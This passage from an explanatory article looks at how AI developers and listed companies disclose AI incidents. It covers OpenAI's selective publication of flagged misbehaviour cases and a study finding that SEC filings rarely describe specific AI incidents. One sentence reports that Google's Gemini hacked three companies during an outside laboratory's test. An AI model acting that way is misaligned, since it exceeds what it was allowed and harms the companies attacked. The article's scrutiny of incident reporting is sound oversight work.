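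This also limits what anyone can learn from the published cases. OpenAI warns that these cases don't show how often its models misbehave. Suppose staff flag 200 cases a year and the company publishes 20. The other 180 could be trivial, or they could include ten that would embarrass the company. Readers would see the same 20 reports either way. OpenAI could publish the number of cases staff flag each quarter and let an outside reviewer read the rejected ones, along with the reasons for rejection. An employee whose case is rejected should also be able to take it to that reviewer.

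OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. It also says it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. Common criteria would at least make companies easier to compare. Fischer and Presta describe how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

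### What listed companies tell investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must regularly tell investors about their business and its risks, so investors might expect them to disclose serious AI failures. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked how often companies do so. They started with 1,389 incidents between 2019 and 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, and matched 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. They then searched each company's annual reports, quarterly reports and notices of major events from the 12 months after each incident.

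| What the company's filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or an investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. In the others, for example, a company whose recommendation software had harmed children might have warned investors about recommendation software or about harm to children, but not both.

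To check their searches, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents in full and found no disclosures that the searches had missed. Extending the search period to 18 and 24 months gave the same result. Four companies, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft, accounted for 238 of the 307 incidents, but the share without a specific disclosure was still 92.5% when they left out the five companies with the most incidents.

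The low numbers don't mean the companies broke the law. They have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and most of these incidents did limited harm. The few that appeared in filings tended to involve large sums or legal action, such as reported effects of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at General Motors' robotaxi business, Cruise. Companies described the incident or its legal consequences in only two of the 42 most severe cases. The study detected no effect of severity on disclosure, but with just seven such disclosures in total, it could easily have missed one.

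Even if companies followed the disclosure rules perfectly, these filings would be a poor way to learn about faults. A company with $300 billion in annual revenue may reasonably decide that a $10 million loss from a fault is unimportant to investors, even if the fault also caused thousands of people to be wrongly refused loans. The study leaves out private companies, which accounted for another 243 incidents in the database. It also didn't cover company blogs or press releases, so some of the 300 incidents without a specific disclosure may have been explained there.

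American cybersecurity rules offer a possible alternative. Listed companies must report important cybersecurity incidents under a specific heading, but had no equivalent duty for AI incidents during the period that Chincholikar and Chawla studied. A similar heading for AI would make serious cases easier to find, but companies would still only have to report incidents that matter to investors. An engineer at another company would need to know which system failed, under what conditions and whether the repair worked, and investors have little use for most of that.
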